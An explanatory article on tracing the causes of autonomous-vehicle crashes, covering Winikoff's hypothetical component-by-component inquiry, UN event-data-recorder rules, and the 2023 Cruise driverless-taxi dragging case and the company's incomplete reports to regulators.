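### The car that "could not stop"

An investigator needs to trace causes through the whole system. In the 2024 workshop paper *Towards Engineering Explainable Autonomous Systems*, Winikoff imagines an inquiry into a self-driving car that has hit a pedestrian. The investigator asks the car why it didn't stop. It answers that another car was close behind and that it could not perform an alternative manoeuvre. The investigator asks about the manoeuvre and eventually finds that the image-processing module had not recognised the pedestrian, who was carrying packages, as a human.

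Winikoff spells out only the first answer. The paper's design for such a car has three components, which suggest how the rest of the inquiry might go:

1. The sensing and control component reports that it detected an obstacle. It didn't brake hard because of the car behind, so it asked the rules component about changing lanes.
2. The rules component reports that there was a car alongside, so it passed the problem to the planner.
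3. The planner reports that slowing slightly and hitting the obstacle was the least bad option. Its first priority is to protect pedestrians, followed by vehicles with people in them and then empty vehicles and property.
4. The investigator asks why it protected the other cars before a pedestrian. The planner reports that it had no information about a pedestrian.
5. The investigator returns to the sensing component and finds that it had misclassified the person because the packages hid part of their body.

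Each answer is true, but an investigator who stopped after the first would think the crash was unavoidable. One who stopped after the third might blame the planner, even though its priorities were reasonable.

Crash investigators need to be able to question each part of a car's answer separately, and each fact needs a link to the component that supplied it. Winikoff proposes a separate "black box" recorder for every component, because a planner and a camera system need to store different things. Questions about why the car did not do something are harder to answer, because the recorders would have to include the options it rejected, or investigators would have to run the relevant component again. Winikoff leaves open how to limit storage and prevent tampering.

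### What the required recorders store

Recorders required by regulation store far less. UN Regulation No. 160 covers event data recorders, which keep a few seconds of data around a crash. They record the car's speed, brake and accelerator use, the change in speed on impact, and the state of the seat belts and airbags. They don't have to store images, location, or the date and time.

A collision with a pedestrian may not trigger a recording. The usual trigger is a change in speed of more than 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds, but if a 1,600 kg car hits a 75 kg person at 40 km/h, the impact itself slows the car by only about 2 km/h. The recorder would then save the data only if something else triggered it, such as an airbag or a bonnet that pops up to protect pedestrians.

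UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, requires a second recorder, mainly to establish whether the human or the system was driving. It logs when the system switches on or off, asks the driver to take over, starts an emergency manoeuvre, detects a collision, or begins a minimal-risk manoeuvre, which is meant to bring the car to a safe stop. More recent UN rules, whose text a working party settled in early 2026, cover automated driving systems in general. They also require the manufacturer to present a structured safety argument with evidence, allow audits of how it manages safety, and report on how its vehicles perform on the road.

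In Winikoff's example, the two required recorders might show that the system was in control and the car hardly braked. They would not show that the system had misclassified a pedestrian or rejected a lane change. Under the IEEE's transparency standard, the recorder would ideally also include internal decisions. But even a complete log can't list a person the sensors missed. It also can't show whether the car would have stopped if it had recognised the pedestrian. Investigators would have to simulate that.

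### The Cruise collision in San Francisco

A vehicle can also have a good record while its operator gives regulators a poor account. On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 6 metres.

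The taxi recorded enough data to explain why it moved a second time. Exponent, an engineering firm that examined the crash for Cruise, found that the software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so the taxi tried to move out of traffic instead of staying where it was. A side camera had captured the woman's legs, but the software had failed to keep track of her.

Cruise employees knew about the dragging by the next morning, but the company's public statement covered only the first part of the collision. In meetings with regulators, employees tried to play the full video but did not point out the dragging. According to a review that Cruise commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, internet problems probably prevented some officials from seeing the video clearly. A written report to the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, also left out the dragging.

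California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. In 2024 the company agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty. In a separate agreement with federal prosecutors, it admitted submitting a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

Much of what Cruise first told the public was true. Another driver had caused the initial collision, and the taxi had braked. Regulators who had only that account would have had little reason to ask what happened after the taxi stopped. The United States doesn't apply the UN regulations, but if regulators had directly received a log like the one in Regulation No. 157, it could have listed a manoeuvre after the collision. That would have given them a reason to ask for the rest of the video, although the log would not have shown that a woman was under the car.
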